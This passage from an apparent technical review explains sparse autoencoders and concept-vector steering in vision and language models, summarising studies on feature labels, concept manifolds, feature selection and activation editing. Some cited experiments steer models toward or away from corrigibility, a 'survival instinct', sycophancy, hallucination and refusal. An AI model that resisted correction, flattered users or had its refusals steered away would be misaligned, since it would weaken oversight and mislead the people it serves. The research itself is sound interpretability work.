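Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that sparse autoencoders and NMF are versions of one problem, as are PCA and clustering. Each method minimises the NMF objective, ‖A − UWᵀ‖², under different restrictions:

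| Method | Codes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | A single nonzero entry, equal to 1 | Unrestricted |
| PCA | Unrestricted | Perpendicular, length one |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few nonzero entries, computed by a network | Unrestricted |

The usual encoders also make the code non-negative, so a sparse autoencoder has the same sign constraints as semi-NMF, with the same benefits and drawbacks. Its reconstructions may contain negative values even at a layer where ReLU keeps the activations non-negative.

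Sparse autoencoders learn much larger dictionaries than the factorizations in the previous section, which used from a handful to a few hundred features, often for one class or topic. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a range from twice as many features as the layer has neurons to over 100 times as many. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on broad collections of data, so one dictionary can serve many concepts.

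Such sizes are practical because the encoder computes a code in one step, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimization problem for every new activation. The one-step code is somewhat less accurate. For the activation (4.0, 4.8, 1.0, 0) from the previous section, an encoder that uses the ideal detecting directions gives the same code as ordinary least squares, but with the negative leash entry replaced by zero. Its squared error is 0.54, compared with 0.52 for non-negative least squares. The gap is small here, but Barez and colleagues note that classical methods, which solve for each code, sometimes still produce better dictionaries. Training an autoencoder is also a large job, and different random starting points can produce substantially different features.

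NMF and sparse autoencoders both lose information, for different reasons. An NMF dictionary with fewer features than neurons can represent only combinations of those features. A sparse autoencoder has more than enough features to describe every possible activation, but may use only a few at a time. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the loss at the next-to-last layer of ResNet50 and found a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. They did not include sparse autoencoders, so their results do not show whether NMF or a sparse autoencoder loses less.

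For language models, the usual measure is *loss recovered*, which compares the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction in place to its loss when zeros replace the activation. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 10 with zeros and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 95 per cent, even though the reconstruction raises the model's loss by a fifth.

### Labels

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions. To label a feature, researchers run many inputs through the network, collect the inputs with the highest code entries for that feature, and ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label a TopK dictionary of 12,288 sentence features. One feature responds to summaries of music reviews, another to descriptions of the places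 a storm hit hardest, and a third to the punk band the Ramones.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly may not represent the rest. The feature could respond to something else at lower strengths, or miss many cases of what its label names. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. Setting the general feature to zero would therefore have no effect on "short".

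A label also describes what the encoder detects, while an edit uses the decoder, so the label is only a prediction of what the edit will do. Barez and colleagues suggest three tests of this prediction. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the output, activating only that feature should produce the concept, and the effect should be limited to that concept.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the labels of 65,536 features of the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 with the features' effects. An automatic tool chose each label from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. The researchers then gave LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, a plain white image, fixed one feature at a high value and asked for a one-word description. Activating the feature labeled "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher",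 but the feature labeled "file cabinet" produced "fax" and the one labeled "rubble" produced "shadow".

Only 18.8 per cent of the features scored high both on how well the label fitted and on how closely the steered answer matched the label. Another 19.9 per cent had a well-fitting label but a poor match. "High" meant above the average for this dictionary, so we cannot infer from these percentages how many features would be good enough for a particular use. But a well-fitting label is weak evidence that steering will produce a matching answer, since roughly half of the features with such a label scored low on the second measure.

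*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models, where a label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can describe when the feature is active without describing what it controls.

### One concept, several features

A concept can occupy several features because a larger dictionary splits it more finely, but also because the concept does not lie along a single direction. The circle of weekdays described earlier is one example. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved arrangements, which they call *manifolds*, for colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the average activation for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the model's predictions, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

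A dictionary can represent a curved set in two main ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*, a small fixed group of features represents the whole set jointly. All of them are active for every day, and the day depends on their relative strengths. Suppose three perpendicular features represent the week, and a day at angle θ on the circle has the code

1 + cos θ, 1 + cos(θ − 120°), 1 + cos(θ − 240°)

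Monday, at 0°, has the code (2, 0.5, 0.5), and Tuesday, a seventh of the way around the circle, has (1.62, 1.37, 0.01). The three entries add up to 3 at every point on the circle, so changing only one of them can't turn one day into another. Setting Monday's first entry to zero, for example, gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 1 and doesn't represent any day.

In the second way, *tiling*, each feature covers a patch of the curve, such as Saturday and Sunday. A single weight then has a clear meaning. In the concept "days of the week", setting the weekend feature's weight to zero removes the weekend and leaves the other days. But zeroing that feature in the activation for a particular Saturday leaves the activation with no day, and changing Saturday to Monday requires lowering one feature and raising another.

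Tiling can also produce many partly redundant features that overlap on the same stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*. Zeroing one of them may have little effect on the day it seems to represent, because its neighbours still carry the information. It may also slightly weaken the representation of several other days.

To see which case occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None represented a manifold with a compact group of features. Reconstructing a curved manifold took many more features than it has dimensions, which suggests dilution. When the inputs were years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade. When the inputs were days, the regions where features were active had different shapes in different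 autoencoder designs. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each encoder design can respond only to regions of certain shapes, and therefore works well only for concepts laid out that way.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with single features is often unreliable, because changing one feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. The explanation is plausible, but their steering experiments moved activations between averages for whole concepts and did not test single features.

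Features that belong to one manifold may point in different directions, so comparing decoder columns is a poor way to find them. Statistics on which features are active together work better. Features that jointly span a curve tend to be active at the same time, while features that tile it tend not to be. A method based on both patterns recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because features with mixed meanings make the statistics less clear.

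### Assigning features to concepts

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may lack the feature a user wants. The large CLIP dictionary that Kulkarni and colleagues studied covered 96 per cent of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28 per cent of 20,000 common English words. Supervised variants use labelled examples to reserve features for chosen concepts.

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025) reserved the first few code entries of a TopK autoencoder for specific concepts and added a loss term that pushes each entry towards 1 if its concept is present and 0 if it is absent. This guided autoencoder was trained on Llama 3 8B to recognise toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. Its best single feature for a concept detected it with 86 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 70 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder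 needed about 41 features to match that accuracy.

However, some of the concept remained outside its feature. For toxicity, the published scores imply that removing the best feature and using the next best lowered accuracy only from 78 to 71 per cent, so editing the reserved feature would leave much of the information in place. Härle and colleagues found that stronger guidance made reconstructions slightly worse, and that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical.

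*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2025) applied the idea to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5. It started with an ordinary TopK autoencoder and assigned each of 20 objects and 50 styles to the feature that responded most selectively to it. Further training added a loss term that rewarded the feature for being active whenever the prompt named its concept. This term does not penalize the feature for responding when the concept is absent, so the sparsity penalty has to discourage that.

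An edit is much easier to set up when each concept has one feature. Removing an object with the unsupervised method SAeUron meant trying 30 possible groups of features at 7 strengths, or 210 combinations, whereas with SAEmnesia only the 7 strengths have to be tried. SAEmnesia's average score for removing objects while preserving everything else was 91.5 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for SAeUron and 94.3 per cent for SalUn, which changes the image model's own weights.

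The main drawback is that the set of features is fixed. For a new concept, the user has to retrain the autoencoder or settle for the closest existing feature. Similar objects still interfere with one another, and Cassano and colleagues doubt that one feature per concept would remain workable for 20,000 concepts or more.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, defined all the features in advance rather than discovering them. They built about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes such as hair colour, pose and setting, and reserved a block of ten code entries for each attribute. The block takes the same learned values for every prompt that contains the attribute and is zero for all others. The basic version has no encoder, since the prompts already determine which blocks are active.

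Editing means zeroing a block to remove an attribute, filling it in to add one, or doing both to swap attributes. In more than 50 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, swapping the hair colour worked every time, including in combinations absent from training. El Harzli and colleagues caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes change other parts of the image. Because the values are shared, the learned code can only represent an attribute as present or absent, so it cannot distinguish light fog from heavy fog.

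Some hybrid methods assign only part of the dictionary to chosen concepts. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature for each listed concept and trains the rest to improve the reconstruction. Kulkarni and colleagues instead delete the features that score worst on labels and steering, then train new ones for concepts the remaining dictionary lacks. This improved interpretability by an average of 32 per cent and steering by an average of 14.5 per cent across their models and measures.

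## Finding the weights that define a concept

Unless someone reserved features for chosen concepts during training, a dictionary gives no indication of which features make up a concept. Finding the concept weights is then a separate step, for which there are four main methods:

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of average codes | Codes of examples with and without the concept | A positive or negative weight for every feature |
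| Normalised score | The same codes, at each step of generating an image | A short list of features |
| Sparse classifier | The same codes, with labels | Positive or negative weights for a few features |
| Sparse approximation | An existing concept vector and the decoder | Positive or negative weights for a few features |

Researchers can also group the features that are active on a single image, or choose features by their effect on the output.

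### Comparing average codes

The simplest method compares two sets of examples, like the recipes for concept vectors, but uses codes instead of activations:

wᵢ = (mean of cᵢ with the concept) − (mean of cᵢ without it)

Suppose photographs of dogs in parks have average code entries of 5 for dog, 3 for grass and 2 for leash. If the comparison photographs show empty lawns, with averages of 0, 4 and 0, the weights are the differences, 5, −1 and 2. The negative weight means only that the dog photographs contain less grass than the lawns do. If the comparison photographs were street scenes with no dogs, grass or leashes, the grass weight would be 3. Weights can therefore be negative even though code entries cannot, and they depend on which comparison photographs the user chooses.

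These weights also explain the ordinary difference-of-averages vector v. Averaging the dictionary equation over each set and subtracting gives

v = w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ + (mean error with the concept − mean error without it)

The constant b cancels. The weighted features therefore add up to v except for the difference in average reconstruction error.

In a real dictionary, thousands of features may have small nonzero weights, often because of accidental differences between the two sets. Researchers therefore rank the features and keep the top ones, but ranking by the size of wᵢ favours features that always have large values. A feature that averages 50 with the concept and 45 without it has a weight of 5. It ranks above one that averages 2 with the concept and 0 without it, although the second is much more specific to the concept.

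Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several rankings, including one that corrects for scale:

score = (m⁺ − m⁻)/m⁺ × (f⁺)ᵖ

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the feature's average code entries with and without the concept, f⁺ is the share of examples with the concept that activate the feature, and p sets how much this share counts. With p = 0.2, the first feature scores 0.1 if it is active on every example with the concept, and the second scores 0.79 even if it is active on only 30 per cent of them.

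The comparison used six emotions and a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. GPT 5.2 judged whether each ranking's top 50 features fitted the emotion, based on the tokens that each feature promotes. On average, the top 50 contained 27.8 relevant features when ranked by the corrected score, 25.0 when ranked by the difference in how often a feature is active, and 16.5 when ranked by the plain difference of averages. All the rankings together contained 49.5, so even the best one left out almost half of these. The number of relevant features kept rising steadily down to rank 50, so the list had no natural cutoff.

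### The normalised score in SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, compare shares of the total code instead of raw averages. They worked with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and computed a score for every feature at each step:

scoreᵢ = μᵢ⁺ / (μ₁⁺ + … + μₘ⁺) − μᵢ⁻ / (μ₁⁻ + … + μₘ⁻)

μᵢ⁺ and μᵢ⁻ are the feature's average code entries at that step with and without the concept. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a feature averages 6 with the concept and 3 without it, but the totals over all features are 200 and 100. The feature makes up 3 per cent of the code in both cases, so its score is zero. The plain difference would have given it a weight of 3 just because images of the concept activate everything more strongly.

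The examples came from 80 prompts for each object and 20 for each style. Most features scored close to zero, and Cywiński and Deja selected the features that scored above a tuned percentile. They used the score only to select features, and set the new strengths with a separate rule.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs to only one concept, because the comparison set averages over all the others. For example, a fur feature might make up 4 per cent of the code for dogs and for cats, and none of the code for 18 other objects. Its average share across the 19 objects other than dogs is about 0.2 per cent, so it scores 3.8 per cent for "dog", but removing it would also affect cats. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) addresses such overlap during training by adding a signal that pushes the codes of different concepts apart.

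### Training a sparse classifier on the codes

The methods so far score each feature separately. A linear classifier weighs them jointly by predicting from the whole code whether the concept is present:

prediction = β₀ + β₁c₁ + … + βₘcₘ

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ(|β₁| + … + |βₘ|). The second term is the L1 penalty again, now applied to the weights, and it sets most of them to exactly zero. A concept vector is the sum of the remaining features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its weight.

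One worked example found weights for "AI and computers" in Gemma 2 2B from 64 pairs of sentences, such as one about language models generating text paired with one about authors writing by hand. A preliminary test narrowed about 16,000 features to the 2,000 that individually best separated the two groups of sentences. The classifier then kept 82 of these, 48 with positive weights and 34 with negative. It classified 88.5 per cent of the held-out sentences correctly, but the published scores suggest there were only 26.

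The largest positive weights belonged to features labelled as technological innovation and software architecture. Features for emotional relationships and fortune cookies had negative weights. The fortune cookie weight is probably an accident of the examples, and a user who notices it can delete it and rebuild the vector. Negative weights also affect steering, because subtracting the vector adds their features. When a large multiple of the vector was subtracted and the model was asked what it was, it described itself as a woman of the sea and the moon.

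As with concept vectors, the best weights for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it. The penalty makes this worse when features are redundant. If "lawn" and "meadow" are always active together, the classifier can detect grass from either one and may give the other a weight of zero. An edit based on these weights would leave part of the grass in place.

### Why the encoder misreads concept vectors

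A user who already has a concept vector may want to know what it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that an obvious method, passing the vector through the encoder, gives a misleading result.

Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a multiple-choice question followed by either the corrigible answer or the other one. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer token in layer 14. They encoded this vector with a public sparse autoencoder, and then encoded a vector of zeros for comparison:

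| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The code for a vector of zeros should be empty, but it has nonzero entries because the encoder adds a constant offset for each feature. These offsets also dominate the codes of concept vectors, which have much smaller norms than activations and so give small values when multiplied by the encoder's directions. As a result, four of the five strongest features for corrigibility would have appeared for any concept.

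Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this, because the vector lacks a component that activations share across all prompts. In the direction of feature 4888, this component is strongly negative, and the encoder has learned a large positive offset to cancel it. Suppose the component is −90 and the offset is +90, so the feature normally stays near zero. Both the corrigible and the other activations contain the −90, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The encoder still adds 90 to the difference, and the feature appears strongly active. Making the vector ten times as long leaves the shared component at zero, so nothing cancels the offset.

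The encoder also cannot produce negative weights. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts. A faithful description of the vector would give these features negative weights, but the encoder gives them zero, as if they had nothing to do with corrigibility. Feature 14004, for example, was strongly active on the negative prompts and inactive on the positive ones, but its weight was 0.00.

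When an encoder drops a negative weight, it can also report a positive weight for a feature that isn't part of the concept. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Subtracting feature 14004 therefore moves the vector towards feature 3517, which the encoder reported as part of the concept. In the invented dictionary, even an ideal encoder without offsets would give the vector 5 × dog − 2 × grass a 5 for dog and a 0 for grass. If the dictionary also had a "carpet" feature with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to grass, subtracting grass would add 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 to the carpet's measured strength. A person reading the code would wrongly conclude that the concept included carpet.

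Mayne and colleagues found similar problems for other behaviours. They suggest these may explain why earlier researchers found irrelevant features in encoded concept vectors, and why vectors rebuilt from such codes often steered poorly.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting one code from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can give negative weights. Averaged over the pairs, the result is the difference between the average codes. By the equation above, this accounts for all of v except the difference in reconstruction error. Mayne and colleagues did not test the method, and they warn that each difference contains errors from two reconstructions. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) uses much the same procedure. It encodes the last token of each prompt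 in a pair separately and compares the average codes, keeping only features whose difference is consistent across pairs.

### Approximating a concept vector from decoder directions

Encoding before subtracting requires the original examples. If only the vector is available, the user can ignore the encoder and look for a few decoder directions that add up to it:

minimise ‖v − (a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ)‖², with at most k of the weights a₁ to aₘ nonzero

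The weights can be negative, and there are no offsets. Checking every possible set of k features would take too long, so programs build the set one feature at a time. *Self-Expressive Decompositions for Matrix Approximation and Clustering* (2015) describes a standard procedure, *orthogonal matching pursuit*:

1. Start with the whole vector as the remainder.
2. Add the feature whose dot product with the remainder is largest, ignoring its sign.
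3. Recompute the weights of all the chosen features by least squares, and subtract their sum from the vector to get a new remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k features or the remainder is small enough.

For the vector 5 × dog − 2 × grass, which is (4.0, 1.8, −1.6, 0), the dot products are 4.28 for dog, −0.20 for grass and −0.96 for leash. The procedure picks dog first. Subtracting 4.28 × dog changes the dot products to −1.74 for grass and −0.96 for leash, so the procedure picks grass next. Least squares then gives weights of exactly 5 and −2. Grass's dot product was initially closer to zero than leash's because grass overlaps with dog, and dog's positive contribution canceled most of grass's negative weight.

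Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, used a different search on the image-and-text model LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Each concept vector was the average activation for one class of image minus the average for another. They learned a weight and an on/off switch for every feature in a dictionary of about 32,000, minimising

1 − cos(v, v̂) + λ × (expected number of features switched on)

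where v̂ is the approximation. The cosine ignores length, so this method finds the features' relative weights, and the user has to choose the overall strength.

Fewer than 100 features were enough to approximate these vectors well, while random vectors needed more. In ratings by GPT-4o-mini, approximations with only 20 features steered the model's descriptions about as well as the full vectors did. These ratings correlated strongly with people's judgements. Features with positive weights tended to be active on images of the class being added, and those with negative weights on images of the class being subtracted. This is an independent check on the weights, because the search uses only the features' directions, not whether they are active on the concept.

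A vector can also have more than one good approximation as a weighted sum of features. Mayne and colleagues point out that when two features point in nearly opposite directions, a negative weight on one has almost the same effect as a positive weight on the other. The two choices describe the concept very differently, and the vector alone may not be enough to tell which description is right.

### Cleaning a concept vector

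Once a concept vector has been decomposed into weighted features, the user can raise the weights of the features that belong to the concept and lower the rest. Three methods do this automatically, mainly to make steering more effective.

**Amplifying the most distinctive features.** Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, call their method SDCV. It ranks features by how clearly they separate examples with and without the concept:

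score = |m⁺ − m⁻| / (variance with the concept + variance without it)

SDCV multiplies the code entries of the top k features by a factor between 10 and 100 in every example, leaves the other entries unchanged, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. It then computes a concept vector from the modified activations in the usual way, by training a classifier or by subtracting averages. With averages, the whole procedure reduces to one line:

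new v = v + (factor − 1) × (the sum of wᵢdᵢ over the top k features)

where wᵢ is again the difference of average codes. SDCV therefore doesn't remove the unwanted content. It makes the selected features so strong that the rest matters less.

Zhao and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with six concepts, including flattery of the user, political speech and the sentiment of tweets. They measured how much steering increased the share of 50 answers that showed the intended behaviour. They report that SDCV raised this success rate by 4 to 16 percentage points, but their detailed results include a smaller gain, from 28 to 30 per cent, for corrigibility with subtracted averages. The gain averaged about 9 points for the classifier and 7 for subtracted averages.

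With 50 prompts, each answer counts for 2 points, so several of these gains amount to two or three answers. SDCV also has two extra settings, k and a factor, and Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of them (seven values of k and five factors). Some of the improvement could come from this extra tuning.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues amplified features outside the top k instead for three of the concepts. Steering usually got worse, which supports the idea that the ranking separates useful features from noise. In some cases it stayed about the same, and they suggest that some features outside the top k were also relevant.

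**Using the labels.** Rankings based on code statistics become unreliable when there are few examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, therefore use the features' labels as well. Their method, SAE-RSV, combines three vectors:

new v = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

The method starts with every feature that is more active on the positive examples than on the negative ones. GPT-4o-mini reads the features' labels and sorts the features into relevant and irrelevant. The noise vector is a weighted sum of the irrelevant ones. To find relevant features missing from this initial set, the method searches the rest of the dictionary for labels similar in meaning to those of the relevant features and unlike those of the irrelevant ones. The useful vector is the average of these additional features.

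Wang and colleagues used 50 pairs of examples for each of five behaviours in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested the vectors on 50 open-ended questions. The table shows the percentage of answers with the intended behaviour:

| Behaviour | No steering | Ordinary vector | Fine-tuning | SAE-RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 2 | 20 | 10 | 34 |
| Corrigibility | 88 | 86 | 94 | 98 |
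| Hallucination (making things up) | 2 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24 | 34 | 38 | 44 |
| Survival instinct | 72 | 78 | 80 | 88 |

SAE-RSV also beat the other four baselines, including a linear classifier and another method based on sparse autoencoders. It led the best alternative by 4 to 14 points, or two to seven answers. Wang and colleagues tuned its four settings separately for each behaviour.

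They report that more than 93.6 per cent of the features the original vectors captured were noise, and that these vectors captured only 42.2 per cent of the relevant features. The first figure counts every feature equally, however small its weight, so it doesn't mean that 93.6 per cent of the vector is noise. Both figures also depend on the labels, which often fail to predict the effect of activating a feature.

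The subtraction doesn't set the irrelevant weights to zero either. The noise vector weights each feature by its average on the positive examples alone, whereas v uses the difference between its averages on the positive and negative examples. Suppose a punctuation feature averages 10 on the positive examples and 9 on the negative ones. Its weight in v is only 1, but it makes up a large share of the noise vector, so subtracting that vector may leave it with a substantial negative weight.

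Rankings can also miss parts of a concept that the dictionary has split into several features, because some of those features may score low. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they steered with between 100 and 1,500 of the top-ranked features, adding more soon stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100, so better sets exist, but random draws don't show how to find them.

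Their method, NIFS, takes an existing ranking and works down from the top. Each feature it selects brings along its nearest neighbours, the features most similar to it in direction, from a longer list of candidates. This continues until the set has k features. The neighbours get reduced weights:

neighbour's weight = its average code entry × its highest cosine similarity to a top-ranked feature

For example, a neighbour with an average of 4 and a similarity of 0.6 gets a weight of 2.4.

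Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four rankings, based on the difference in averages, the difference in how often features are active, both differences together, and mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence. The tasks were changing the sentiment of a text, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model relies on a passage or on its training when the two contradict each other. NIFS raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, and 17 of the gains were statistically significant. The gains were mostly small, averaging 1.4 points with a maximum of 4.5. On the task with contradictory passages, an ordinary difference-of-averages vector did slightly better in Gemma (60.3 per cent) than the best ranking with NIFS (60.1 per cent).

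NIFS looks for similar directions, so it can miss related features that point in different directions, such as those that jointly represent a curved concept.

### Learning a dictionary of differences

These methods all use a dictionary trained on ordinary activations. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small dictionary on differences between activations, so that its features are the parts of one contrast. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at two layers each. One contrast was between answers to biomedical questions and general instructions, and the other between unsafe and safe answers.

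The method has four steps:

1. Pair each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts, and subtract. Similar activations often belong to similar tokens, so the difference mainly reflects the context.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with only 16 features, about 4 of them active at a time. The decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is purely a weighted sum of features.
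3. Steer the model with each feature separately, and have GPT-5.4 describe what changed in the answers.
4. Keep the features that are relevant to the positive texts, reliably produce the effect described and don't duplicate one another. Language models make these judgements too.

This avoids the problems that Mayne and colleagues described. The encoder has learned to handle differences, and a feature can represent the removal of something even though the code is still non-negative. Hiramatsu and colleagues lengthened the ordinary difference-of-averages vectors to match the training data, then encoded them. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, with between 9 and 14 of the 16 features active. The biomedical vector, for instance, contained features for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

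A consistency score measures how specific the effect of steering is. The features and the full vector were each used to steer the answers to 128 instructions, and a language model named the main concept that steering had added to each answer. The score is the average similarity in meaning between these concepts, so a vector that always adds the same concept scores 1. The features that passed the filter scored higher on average than the full vector in seven of the eight combinations of model, layer and contrast. For the biomedical contrast at the earlier layer of Llama, for example, the features averaged 0.455 and the full vector scored 0.176.

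But the filter keeps only features with reliable effects, which would raise the scores even if the dictionary contributed nothing. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this by replacing the 16 learned features with 16 randomly chosen differences from the training data and applying the same filter. Across the eight combinations, 13 random vectors passed, compared with 36 learned features. In one combination, no random vectors passed. In the other seven, the average scores were 0.24 for the full vector, 0.30 for the random vectors and 0.42 for the learned features. Filtering alone therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement over the full vector. However, this estimate is based on just 13 random vectors, and more than half of their gain came from a single combination.

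Replacing the sparse autoencoder with singular value decomposition (PCA without first subtracting the average) gave similar consistency scores but different concepts. The autoencoder's advantage was that the user could choose how detailed the concepts were. For the unsafe contrast at the earlier layer of Qwen, increasing the dictionary from 16 to 128 features raised the number that passed the filter from 7 to 33, and the concepts became narrower. With singular value decomposition, the number rose only from 7 to 11.

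## Changing the weights and writing the result back

Concept weights have no effect until someone writes them into an activation or the network's parameters. An editor can change an activation by encoding it, changing some of its code entries and decoding the result. The editor can also multiply decoder directions by their concept weights and add the sum to the activation, with no encoding.

### Four operations

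Suppose a feature has direction d and code entry c. If the reconstruction error stays in place, changing c to c′ changes the activation to

x′ = x + (c′ − c)d

The basic operations differ only in the multiple of d that they add:

| Operation | New code entry | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to s | s | (s − c)d |
| Multiply by m | mc | (m − 1)c d |
| Set to zero | 0 | −c d |
| Add a times the direction | not computed | a d |

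As an example, take a layer with two neurons and the features d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). One activation contains both features and a small reconstruction error:

(2.7, 0.8) = 2d₁ + 1d₂ + (0.1, 0)

Another activation, (2.1, 0), has the same first code entry and the same error, but d₂ is inactive. The operations then give:

| Operation on d₂ | d₂ active, from (2.7, 0.8) | d₂ inactive, from (2.1, 0) |
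|---|---|---|
| Set to 3 | (3.9, 2.4) | (3.9, 2.4) |
| Multiply by 3 | (3.9, 2.4) | (2.1, 0) |
| Set to zero | (2.1, 0) | (2.1, 0) |
| Add 3d₂ | (4.5, 3.2) | (3.9, 2.4) |
| Subtract d₂ | (2.1, 0) | (1.5, −0.8) |

Multiplication cannot introduce an inactive feature, because its entry is zero. Setting the entry brings the feature to the same level in every activation, while adding the direction increases whatever level is already there, so the two give the same result only if the feature is inactive. Subtracting a direction is riskier than zeroing the entry, because it also changes activations that lack the feature. The result (1.5, −0.8) contains a negative amount of d₂, which a non-negative code can't represent and which the network may never produce on its own.

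Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, accordingly uses multiplication to remove objects from generated images and addition to insert them.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and *Steering LLMs?* both compute the reconstruction error before an edit and add it back afterwards. Baker leaves the activation in place and subtracts only the change in the selected features' contribution. The two procedures give the same result because everything except the edited features cancels.

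In the example, setting d₂ to zero gives (2.1, 0) with the error and (2.0, 0) without it. The difference is small here, but replacing activations with their reconstructions affects every input, even those in which the edited feature is inactive, and it changes the network's output even when the code is unedited. An experiment that drops the error therefore needs an unedited reconstruction as its baseline, to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of a poor reconstruction.

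Dropping the error does remove any part of the concept it contains, but along with everything else the dictionary failed to capture.

### Overlapping features

Setting d₂ to zero also changes how strongly d₁ appears to be present. The reading along d₁, meaning the projection of the activation onto it, falls from 2.7 to 2.1, although the weight of d₁ was 2 throughout. The cause is overlap, as with dog and grass earlier. Here the cosine similarity is 0.6, and for features of length one the general rule is

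change in the reading along dⱼ = (change in the code entry of dᵢ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

A later layer would avoid this effect if it used the direction (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to d₂. It would get 2.1 before and after the edit.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 100 features related to refusing requests overlap with their nearest neighbours at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour averaged 0.39 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.55 in one of 65,536. Adding 10 times a feature's direction would therefore raise the reading along its nearest neighbour's direction by an average of about 4 in the smaller dictionary and 5.5 in the larger one.

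Overlap can also make an edit look more effective. Khan and colleagues looked for the lowest strength at which each feature raised the share of refused requests by 10 percentage points. Features crowded by close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, both at layer 20. This is likely because the neighbours also promote refusal. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

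Part of an easily steered feature's effect may therefore come from features the editor did not choose. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal and did not measure side effects. Among the Qwen3 8B features that reached the target, crowding did not predict the strength required.

### Choosing the layer, tokens and patches

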